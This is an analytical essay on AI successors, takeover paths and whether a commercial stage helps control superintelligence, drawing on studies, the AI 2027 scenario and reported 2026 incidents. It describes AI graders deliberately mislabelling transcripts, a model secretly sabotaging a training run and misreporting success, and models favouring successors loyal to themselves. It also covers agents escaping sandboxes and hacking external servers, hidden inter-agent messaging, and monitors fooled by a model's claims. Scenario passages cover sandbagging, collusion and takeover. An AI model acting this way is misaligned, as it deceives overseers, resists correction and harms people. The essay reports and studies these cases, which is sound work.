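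The instructions told the grader that its company would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 86 per cent of its answers. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would discourage the behaviour, the rate fell to 17 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74 to 3 per cent. The transcripts were the same, so the expected effect on future models must have changed the labels. In their written reasoning, some graders acknowledged that the model in the transcript had refused, but said an honest label would teach later models to obey harmful orders.

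Stricter definitions reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 7 per cent, mostly because it stopped giving valid labels at all. When Lynch and colleagues added an option to decline, the Claude models usually took it but still gave a false label in 4 to 27 per cent of cases. Four models from other companies mislabelled 1 to 14 per cent under the original instructions. The researchers had chosen issues that Claude models tend to care about, so these lower rates don't show that the other models are more trustworthy.

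The graders were trying to pass on a value that many people would approve of, the refusal to do harm, rather than defend their own positions. They lost nothing by giving a false label, and doing so made it slightly more likely that a future model would share the value. This is successor alignment on a very small scale. False labels are still a problem for developers, who need accurate ones whether or not they agree with the graders' reasons.

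In another of the team's simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered directly with a training run. It worked for a fictional project that was about to remove part of a model's capacity for introspection, and the project leader had overruled its objection. In one run, Gemini replaced a key file with zeros so that the procedure would change nothing, then reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked specific questions. Gemini interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the project team. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini, and Gemini mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

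The experiment closest to the original puzzle gave models control over a successor. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five openly available models on short statements about what the word "I" means. Different versions of the training taught a model that it was its weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. None of the statements was about wanting anything. The researchers then told each model that it had developed a much more capable successor and would soon retire, and asked it how to set up the successor.

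| What the model had learned that it was | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model first | Successor follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its family of models | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The untrained models' seemingly reassuring answers depended on having the operator as an option. In a different scenario, where the successor could have either the model's own preferences or different ones, the same models chose their own 98 per cent of the time. All of these answers were multiple-choice responses to imaginary situations, and the researchers trained each version only once. A model trained on 1,200 statements about its identity may just be answering as the character they describe.

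Even so, the results bear on an assumption Gans and Salib share, that an incumbent will see a misaligned successor as a threat to something it values. Models differed in what they treated as a threat, depending on what they took themselves to be. A model that identified with its weights usually objected to their deletion but accepted being shut down if an identical copy survived elsewhere. One that identified with its model family could treat a successor as part of itself. Hao and Ho point out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published guidelines settle what a model should regard as itself, so training may settle the question without anyone choosing the answer.

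## What happens when the stronger system arrives

A successor can be far more capable than the incumbent and still have no power when its training ends. The incumbent has the customers, the passwords and its users' trust. A successor can inherit these, take them by force, bargain for them or fail to get them.

### Four ways to displace an incumbent

In an ordinary upgrade, the developer replaces the model behind a service with a new one, as Anthropic did when it replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 within five months. This is easy when customers already depend on the service. A hospital that has let one model order its drugs for five years will probably give the next version the same permissions without debating the question again.

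In a seizure, the successor or whoever controls it takes over by force, hacking or fraud, as a leading power might after Bostrom's second transition. The economy's dependence on commercial AI could help or hinder the attacker. If most banks and power companies run on two or three models, breaking into those models gives the attacker access to most of both industries. But an economy full of commercial AI also has capable defenders, and an attacker that still needs the economy has to avoid wrecking it.

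Systems of similar strength may prefer a bargain or a merger to a fight that both could lose. Governments would have to approve the deal, but they would depend on advice from the systems that negotiated it, which makes approval more likely.

The successor fails if people and the incumbent systems resist it in time. Resistance is easier if society can still get by with the incumbents, and harder if the successor's developer also runs services that everyone needs during the dispute.

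| Way | Lead needed | Resources needed | Secrecy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Slightly better or cheaper | The developer's own | None, unless the successor has goals to hide |
| Seizure | Long enough to act before rivals can defend themselves | Computers and equipment that opponents cannot cut off | Nearly complete until the attack |
| Bargain or merger | None | Enough strength to hurt the other side, and a way to check promises | Only if the terms would alarm people |
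| Failed takeover | Too short to overcome the resistance | Fewer than the combined opposition has | The successor loses it too early |

### How long a lead a seizure needs

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat seizing power as a race between attack and defence. Suppose the leading system needs *A* days to plan and carry out an attack. Its nearest rival needs *D* days to prepare a defence but starts *L* days later. The leader wins if *A* is less than *L* + *D*. If the rival starts 30 days behind and needs 20 days to prepare, the attack succeeds only if it takes less than 50 days.

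The length of takeoff doesn't affect this condition if it is the same for both systems. A slow takeoff therefore doesn't prevent a single winner unless it also shortens the lead or gives defenders an advantage. In one illustration, someone expects the lag to last months while attack and defence take days, and the model gives a probability of at least 92 per cent for a single winner. The model assumes that an attack always succeeds against an unprepared rival, that there is only one round and that the two systems cannot bargain.

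The same lead in time also gives a bigger advantage when AI improves faster. Suppose two systems improve at the same exponential rate and one is three months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. The blogger Beren points out that training a new model often takes three to six months, which leaves time for very few rounds of improvement in a close race. With a short lead, a system might hack rival laboratories and plant faults in their code, but winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take too long.

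Rivals can also combine. A system with 30 per cent of the world's power could beat any one of five others with 14 per cent each, but it would lose to three of them together. Beren compares this to multiplayer strategy games, in which players join forces against whoever is ahead, and concludes that several AI systems would probably coexist unless one improved extremely fast. Alliances have been harder to form in history than in games, where players communicate instantly and care mainly about winning. AI systems might be more like these players than like historical empires.

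Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave some reasons to expect the opposite on the AXRP podcast. A company with better AI gets more value from each chip, so it could outbid its rivals for chips, and a government might come to trust one company's systems above all others. Many systems could also become one without a war. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that rival systems might build a joint successor or fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing. They count copies that do not seriously compete with each other as one AI, so the number of systems is partly a matter of definition.

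Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with many systems than with one. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, people have a 10 per cent chance of having an advocate when a single system wins. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be advocates, and they could join coalitions that protect people. This comparison assumes that each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If all developers use the same flawed training method, there may be no advocates. People could also die in wars between AI systems, even if some of the systems were on their side.

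### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed story of a successor's arrival, includes all four ways. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, a system called Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research and guards its computer network. It also seems to be sabotaging safety work. An older system, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which suggests they had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. A whistleblower tells the press, and with DeepCent only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

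In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4, running as 300,000 copies at sixty times human speed, designs its successor, Agent-5. It does most of this work openly, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 takes much the same research as aligning it to the company's rules. Agent-4 has many conflicting goals and has not worked out which of them it endorses, so it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 and leaves the details for later.

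Agent-5 gains its position through an ordinary upgrade. OpenBrain installs it in November and uses older models to monitor it, but most are too weak to do so and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 also creates a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but always reports that Agent-5 means no harm. By December, cabinet officials and military leaders depend on its advice. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it mostly follows the rules and gathers influence. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

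The public gets access to Agent-5 only in 2028, and most of the economic change comes after that. By then, AI has taken over a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment is still within its normal range. The scenario therefore has only a short commercial stage before the point of no return, and officials come to depend mainly on the successor. After a longer commercial stage, officials would already trust the earlier systems, so the successor would not have to win that trust.

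Agent-5 then secretly agrees with DeepCent's misaligned system that they will support each other against people. Each persuades its own government to build weapons and robot factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the two governments agree to replace both systems with Consensus-1, which the two systems design together. It inherits its designers' goals, though the governments believe it will serve everyone. Once robots can run the economy without people, Consensus-1 seizes what people still control and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Agent-4's goals have survived two replacements, so an incumbent can lose its position and still get much of what it wanted.

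### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, so they have to message one another in English. Researchers also isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its work. The versions' lies contradict one another, which reveals that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it needed to align its successor to itself. The company shuts it down and restarts older models, including Agent-3, to continue the work.

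OpenBrain can do this only because it still has usable older models, and it loses its lead as a result. Its next system, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To compensate, the president gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of five American competitors, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can read its plans and use what they learn to build an aligned system, Safer-2. By April 2028, they have a superintelligence, Safer-4, which they believe is aligned, though they cannot be sure.

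This ending also includes a merger. DeepCent's system admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China in exchange for some of the resources in space. The two systems divide the resources according to their relative power and design Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while the Chinese government hears only a cover story. In 2030, a bloodless coup supported by AI replaces the Chinese government. People survive and most become rich, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the strongest AI.

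Lifland said that he and his colleagues had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment in a few months, but could not find believable political events that would give researchers more time. They included a second ending so that readers would not think they were certain of the first.

### Why Agent-4 does not escape

On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave several reasons why Agent-4 stays inside the company instead of escaping onto the internet, as misaligned AIs often do in older stories. The leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped system would probably fall behind the ones that remained inside. Someone might also notice the escape and turn people against the system. Inside the company, Agent-4 can shape its successor and eventually advise the government.

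Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that escape might still make sense for a system that could not align its successor. The system would have less to lose because its developer would replace it anyway, and a copy outside the company could act without waiting for human approval. These reasons would be stronger for an ordinary commercial model that its developer plans to retire and does not use for research.

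Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why a superintelligence would wait more than two years to kill everyone. Lifland answered that it would want factories, power plants and robots that could keep running without people, and would lose very little by waiting. He admitted that he and his colleagues had not thought much about the exact timing. The delay also depends on people continuing to trust the system, since they could seriously damage it before its factories were ready.

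### Revisions and criticisms

When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task was 2028. In the interview, Lifland gave Kokotajlo's median as 2030 and his own as about 2035, with superintelligence around 2036. He warned that recent progress might bring these dates forward, and Kokotajlo soon moved his forecast for automated coding closer again. Lifland's median time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, compared with about one in AI 2027, but he gave a 20 per cent chance that it would take more than ten.

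The pseudonymous critic titotal found faults in the timeline model behind the scenario. Lifland and his colleagues corrected some of them but rejected the argument that such forecasts have little value. The faults affect the timing of events more than whether one event would lead to the next.

The assumption of a single leading company matters more to the scenario's structure. Beren objects that AI 2027 allows only one dominant system or a coalition of two. Lifland now also thinks a close race is more likely, and says his team could have foreseen it once it was clear that no single company would own most of the computing power. They kept the assumption because changing it would have meant rewriting the whole story. If three companies were equally advanced, Agent-5 might advise only some officials, and rival systems could look for evidence against it. A secret merger would also need more participants,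 any of which might reveal it.

The individual details are also unlikely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular kind of goal that Agent-4 develops. A story that depended on five independent choices, each with an even chance, would have about a 3 per cent chance of happening as written. Other choices could lead to a similar ending, so this is a better argument against planning for the exact sequence than against taking the danger seriously.

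### Would AI systems fear being next?

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that even a stronger AI system might leave people's property alone because a still stronger one could come later. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He compares the situation to Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, he argues, but people would then wonder who was next and stop working and investing.

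He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and factories. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A world war and a civil war caused part of the collapse, so these figures probably overstate the damage done by seizing property.

Suppose an AI system could gain *g* by taking everything people own. Doing so would set a precedent that makes the system lose *h* if a stronger system arrives, which happens with probability δ. The system does better by leaving people alone when δ*h* is greater than *g*. If *g* is 10 and *h* is 100, it should leave them alone as long as the chance of a stronger successor is above 10 per cent.

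But *h* includes only the extra loss that the precedent causes. Suppose the system owns 100 units, and a stronger successor would take them with probability 0.9 after a precedent and 0.6 without one. Then *h* is 30, and restraint is worthwhile only if δ is above a third. If the successor would take everything with or without the precedent, *h* is 0 and restraint is never worthwhile.

The argument is strongest if AI systems accumulate a lot of property before any of them can seize more. They would then have much to lose, and people's share of the economy might be small enough to make stealing it less tempting. This is why Assadi wants AI systems with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages and own property, and thinks the plan would work better in a slow takeoff. The argument is weaker for a system that is far stronger than everyone else from the start, because it would have no one to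 fear.

Restraint also fails if everyone knows which generation will be the last. If the tenth system is the last, it has no successor to fear, so it takes what it wants. The ninth knows this will happen whatever precedent it sets, so it has no reason to hold back either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier system. Restraint therefore requires that δ be high today and that everyone expect it to stay high.

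Filan raised a version of this problem, suggesting that engineers would eventually reach the most efficient AI possible. When he later described Assadi's argument to Lifland, Lifland answered similarly that intelligence has limits. Assadi replied that an AI system could become obsolete even if nobody could improve its engineering, because fashions and ways of organising companies would keep changing. That might keep the last generation uncertain. But losing customers to a change in fashion is much less dangerous than meeting a stronger system, so it gives a system less reason to worry about precedents.

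Assadi has another argument that does not depend on a stronger successor. If the strongest systems robbed people, weaker AI systems might fear the same treatment and refuse to work for the old wages. Filan answered that the strongest systems could destroy the weaker ones and take over their computers to run copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker systems might deter this by threatening to wreck the computers first. This threat would protect people only while the weaker systems did useful work and saw an attack on people as a warning to themselves.

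*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Salib and Goldstein, proposes similar rights for a different reason. They argue that existing law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that owns a system sharing 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, so the first system has a reason to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other. A contract promising not to attack would be useless, since no one would be left to sue after a successful attack. But many small contracts could make continued trade worth more than a fight.

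Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires people to have something worth selling, whereas Assadi's would apply even if they lived entirely on rents and dividends. Property rights might also make an ordinary upgrade more peaceful, because an incumbent system would lose less if it could keep its savings after its developer replaced it.

### A property system without people

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems robbing people would set a precedent for robbing one another. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer will steal from the neighbours. AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore ours. They might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a new system to enforce their agreements. People could not join in, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

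The condition for restraint then needs another term, *q*, the chance that a later system treats theft from people as a precedent for theft from weaker AI systems. Restraint is the better choice when δ*qh* is greater than *g*. If δ is 0.9, *h* is 30 and *g* is 10, *q* must be above about 0.37. Yudkowsky and Soares think *q* would be close to zero. Alexander gave a similar reason for doubting that AI factions would defend humans as they might defend one another.

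Assadi has partial answers. Neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, so inspecting them may not prove that they are honest, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built system. A far more sophisticated party also doesn't always steal from a less sophisticated one. Amazon is far better organised than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take the seller's stock. But a government can punish both Amazon and the seller, and it might not be able to punish a superintelligence.

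Assadi's own counterexample is Tasmania, where British settlers killed much of the Aboriginal population in a colonial war and removed the survivors to a settlement. He thinks this is the most plausible case of a stronger group gaining by taking everything. The two societies shared no legal system and came into contact suddenly. He expects AI systems that develop inside mixed human and AI companies to behave more like Amazon. A long commercial stage would therefore make his argument more plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a shared history would be enough. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and they would expect the human residents to end up with nearly all the power anyway.

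### When taking everything is a bad investment

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that a superintelligence might restrain itself out of self-interest, even if it had no respect for law or fear of a successor. He imagines one that cares nothing for people but wants zinc, which they produce. If it takes all the zinc, people have little reason to produce more. It may therefore do better to take a share each year, as a dictator who expects to stay in power taxes a population instead of looting it.

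Let *S* be what the system gains by taking everything this year, *s* what it then gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets each year from a tax. Its patience, *d*, is the value it puts today on one unit a year from now. The tax is at least as good as taking everything when *d*(*S* − *s*) is at least *S* − *T*. If *S* is 100, *s* is 5 and *T* is 30, *d* must be at least about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to exceed such a threshold easily, since it has backups and could exist for a very long time.

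The same inequality applies if people can move to the territory of a rival superintelligence, because the first superintelligence then loses part of its future income. Even a system with only one chance to steal might hold back, because people could produce just enough zinc for themselves until the system paid in advance for more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if the system is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

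The prospect of a successor undermines this conclusion. Suppose the system values a unit next year at 0.95 of a unit now, but has a 30 per cent chance of being displaced by a stronger system before then and left with nothing. Its effective patience falls to about 0.67, below the 0.74 threshold, so it takes everything now. Assadi argues that a likely successor gives a system a reason to be careful, but in Thompson's model it gives the system a reason to loot. Thompson also warns that training AI systems to care only about the short term could backfire in this way, even though such systems should have less reason to resist shutdown.

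His model also relies on the superintelligence needing human output. If it could remove people and use their land and electricity to produce 40 units a year itself, *s* would be 40, more than the tax of 30, and no amount of patience would make the tax worthwhile. Thompson replies that people would keep a comparative advantage, so a superintelligence could leave them simple work and spend its own time on something more valuable. But that work would have to be worth more than the resources people use. Horses could still do some work after tractors arrived, but for most of them it was not worth the cost of their feed.

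Thompson suggests that if the system needed nothing from people, they might pay it to do less damage, for example by polluting less. They would need to have something it wanted, and it would have to prefer being paid to taking what it wanted. Even when taxing people is worthwhile for the system, the tax leaves them only enough to stay productive. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, where a patient owner provides food and medical care because healthy workers produce more.

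A superintelligence might also spare people because doing so would take very few of its resources. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent. He suggested that it could move people to somewhere like Antarctica, which would only slightly slow its industrial growth. It might do this if it cared about people even a little, or if it hoped to gain the cooperation of distant aliens who did.

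## Whether a commercial stage makes superintelligence easier to control

A commercial stage gives developers time to learn how to make a superintelligence do what they intend, by working with systems that can misbehave but are still weak enough to correct. If they succeed, people would not have to rely on the superintelligence's restraint. But a commercial stage also gives developers reasons to build more powerful systems before they have learned how to control them.

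### What customers pay for

Customers reward some kinds of control. A hospital will stop paying for a system that ignores its instructions about drugs, so a developer that fixes this fault earns more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that such work is effective. OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked computer systems during a test of hacking skill. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

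But OpenAI made this measurement only after its agents had broken into another company's computers during internal tests. Those tests lacked many of the protections in OpenAI's products. Anthropic also removes some safeguards when it tests its models' hacking skill, to find out what they can do. A successor spends its first months inside the company that built it, so safeguards that exist only in products may come too late.

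Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which customers can notice 80, and its developer fixes half of the remaining noticeable ones every three months. After a year, 5 noticeable faults are left, along with the 20 that customers can't notice. Customers see a sixteenfold improvement, but they would not report four-fifths of the remaining faults. Customer pressure therefore works well for faults that are easy to detect, such as wrong drug doses, but not for a tendency that appears only once a system is strong enough to get away with it. A longer takeoff would help only if someone used the time to look for faults that nobody was complaining about.

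Customers also pay for persistence, which is not always safe. In the hacking test, OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the break-in. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in, 93 per cent came from those 198. A customer would be glad if a bookkeeping system kept looking for a missing invoice, but in the test the same persistence led agents to search other companies' servers for the answers.

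### Learning from small failures

The essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was new, makes an optimistic case for the intermediate stage. It predicts that AI will be modestly better than people at most economic tasks for years, if not decades. Developers could practise managing these systems, some of which would misbehave badly enough to alarm the world without doing permanent damage. The essay's description of AI ability is out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) adds that some faults emerge only when a model is used in the full variety of real situations, so a laboratory that sold nothing before superintelligence would miss them.

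This argument holds only if the takeoff is long enough for repeated repairs. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message for one another on 12 May 2026, and the company announced its new protections 14 weeks later, on 18 August. At that pace, a three-year takeoff would allow about 11 rounds of failure and repair, and a one-year takeoff fewer than four. In AI 2027, Agent-4's apparent sabotage is discovered only about three months before the last month in which people could plausibly keep control, which leaves time for barely one round.

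Learning from commercial systems also requires failures to be visible. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez asked Daniel Kokotajlo why developers couldn't simply keep fixing problems as they arose. He answered that a misaligned system that understood its situation might hide the problem until it no longer needed to. Developers would then learn only from the misaligned systems they detected.

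### The failures of 2026

The best-documented failure of the year is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In May, during training runs, OpenAI's agents found ways to reach the internet and to leave one another notes in a shared internal service, although OpenAI had enabled neither. One team noticed some of this late that month. When the service failed in July, the managers handling the outage did not know that agents were using it as a message board. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and agents soon built another. By 12 July, agents had taken over several groups of Hugging Face's servers while looking for answers to the hacking test.

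Some agents refused to join in, writing that the activity was unethical. One hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted a message telling it to. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on the test. OpenAI says its alert on 19 July led it to the attack, whereas Martin (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

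OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had tried to block it. Its written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. Another AI system graded the work and marked some of its answers correct, which can teach a model to repeat the behaviour. In a different case, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

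An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government therefore could not respond during those three months. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. OpenAI did not name the website in the hospital-bed case, so it is unclear whether the two are the same incident.

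Anthropic disclosed four incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described such incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. The company withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. So developers can initially misdiagnose even a visible failure, and a developer in a hurry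 might fix the internet connection without changing the model.

| Failure | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–12 July | 19–20 July | 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI model spends someone else's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | October |
| OpenAI grading model tries to file false reports | 6 October | Within ten days | By 16 October |
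| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January | August | September |

An October failure that OpenAI does not find until January will be missing from any list made before then, so the most recent failures listed will always seem to have been found quickly. The October case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI now finds failures within days. OpenAI also decides what to publish. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called its reporting process a step in the right direction but noted that it is internal and voluntary. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* describes an episode in which the company's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew about it but chose not to disclose it, and the public learned of it from Reuters. OpenAI replied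 that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

### What the companies changed

Both companies made substantial repairs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for risky work and monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Anthropic built a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asked outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution, and to tell a model not to use the internet instead of saying there is none, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

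To look for a cause, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real exercises that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, more so than the company's public models. The result shows how early failures can be useful, because it links a harmful habit to training, which developers can change. Newer models have also improved. In a reconstruction of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

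OpenAI's sales hardly slowed. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would delay its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

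Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and most training had resumed by the end of August. Earlier in the year, it had stopped work on most new product features while about 150 product engineers improved security, reliability and privacy. Yet it kept training new models and released Fable 5.2 in November. The incidents delayed particular projects at both companies by weeks but did not interrupt the sequence of new models.

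### Whether the lessons apply to stronger systems

Some of these repairs may work only on systems like today's. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the transcripts of its incidents, the monitor missed the worst one. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the repetition led the monitor to accept the claim. A more capable system could presumably write more convincing reasons. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

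Developers can respond by using AI for oversight, which is perhaps the best reason to want capable systems before superintelligence. Anthropic ran a first scan over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, which was more than people could have read. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. However, the monitor that accepted what Mythos 5 told it and the OpenAI grader that tried to file false reports were both AI models too.

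AI systems could also do alignment research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve the problem, but that a billion honest AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might solve it in a few years. This depends on a period when AI systems can make discoveries about alignment but cannot yet deceive the people who check them. That period could last years in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it might last only three months, which Kokotajlo considers hopelessly short. Even a long period would not help if nobody could tell sound results from ones that only looked sound.

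### Competition and the cost of stopping

Careful testing uses time and chips that a rival might spend on its next model. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it watches. With a fixed supply of chips, a company could then do about a sixth less of that work. A company with a comfortable lead can accept that loss, but one a few weeks behind may be tempted to monitor less.

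Pauses and leads both matter more when AI improves faster. If capability doubles every six months, a company that pauses for a month will have AI about 11 per cent less capable than it would have had otherwise, but if capability doubles every month, its AI will be half as capable. Competition therefore shortens testing most in a fast takeoff, when developers have the least experience with the systems they are building.

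Evidence of this pressure predates the July incidents. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it weakened this commitment in February, citing what might happen if one developer paused while others did not. By spring, its teams were producing training exercises faster than its reviewers could check them. Anthropic then froze changes to the exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those it was using. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The freeze shows that a company under pressure can still stop to fix problems, at least when it can see them and the delay is short.

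The government withdrew two new models in June, but stopping an entire industry would be harder. After a commercial stage of several years, hospitals and banks would join the developers in opposing a shutdown, and the developers would have much more money for lobbying. This problem is worst in a long takeoff, when learning from failures also works best. Extra years help only if governments decide early what evidence would justify a shutdown and keep the ability to carry one out.

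Public concern could push the other way. After the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX all supported a pause or slowdown, Martin reports, though other executives saw no need. OpenAI now says that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Companies give up little by making such statements until they act on them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. The article adds that there is no guarantee companies will give themselves enough time, and it includes a prediction that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last. Visible accidents can create support for new laws, but legislatures can pass them in time only if the takeoff is slow enough.

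### A disaster with no single cause

In Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), developers learn enough to keep selling AI but not enough to control a superintelligence. Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes this as his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole. The systems are partly aligned, but they regularly deceive users or try to switch off their guardrails, and some accidents kill people. Companies reply that the benefits outweigh the harm. Hobbhahn thinks they are right about the early systems but worries about the ones that follow.

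In this scenario, the step from AI that can transform the economy to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. At least three developers are within six months of one another, and every improvement leaks to rivals within a few months. Governments fear war, companies fear losing, and the armed forces want the technology without understanding it well. They all behave plausibly given their incentives, and each can blame someone else if something goes wrong. A country might attack before a rival gets too strong, a terrorist group might release an engineered disease, a company or a government might seize power, or an AI system might escape control.

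The events of 2026 match parts of this account closely, including systems that misbehave regularly while people keep buying them. Hobbhahn thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily, which looks too pessimistic so far because OpenAI has paused some of its training, though only for two weeks.

The scenario depends on a takeoff of medium length, because institutions would have no time to get in one another's way during a much faster one and might adapt during a much slower one. It also depends on failures being visible but never bad enough to make people act. A society can get used to a series of small accidents, which is a serious problem for the hope that accidents will prompt people to respond.

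### A deliberately longer commercial stage

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, which describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In effect, it recommends a longer commercial stage. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would be much better if AI companies automated their own jobs last.

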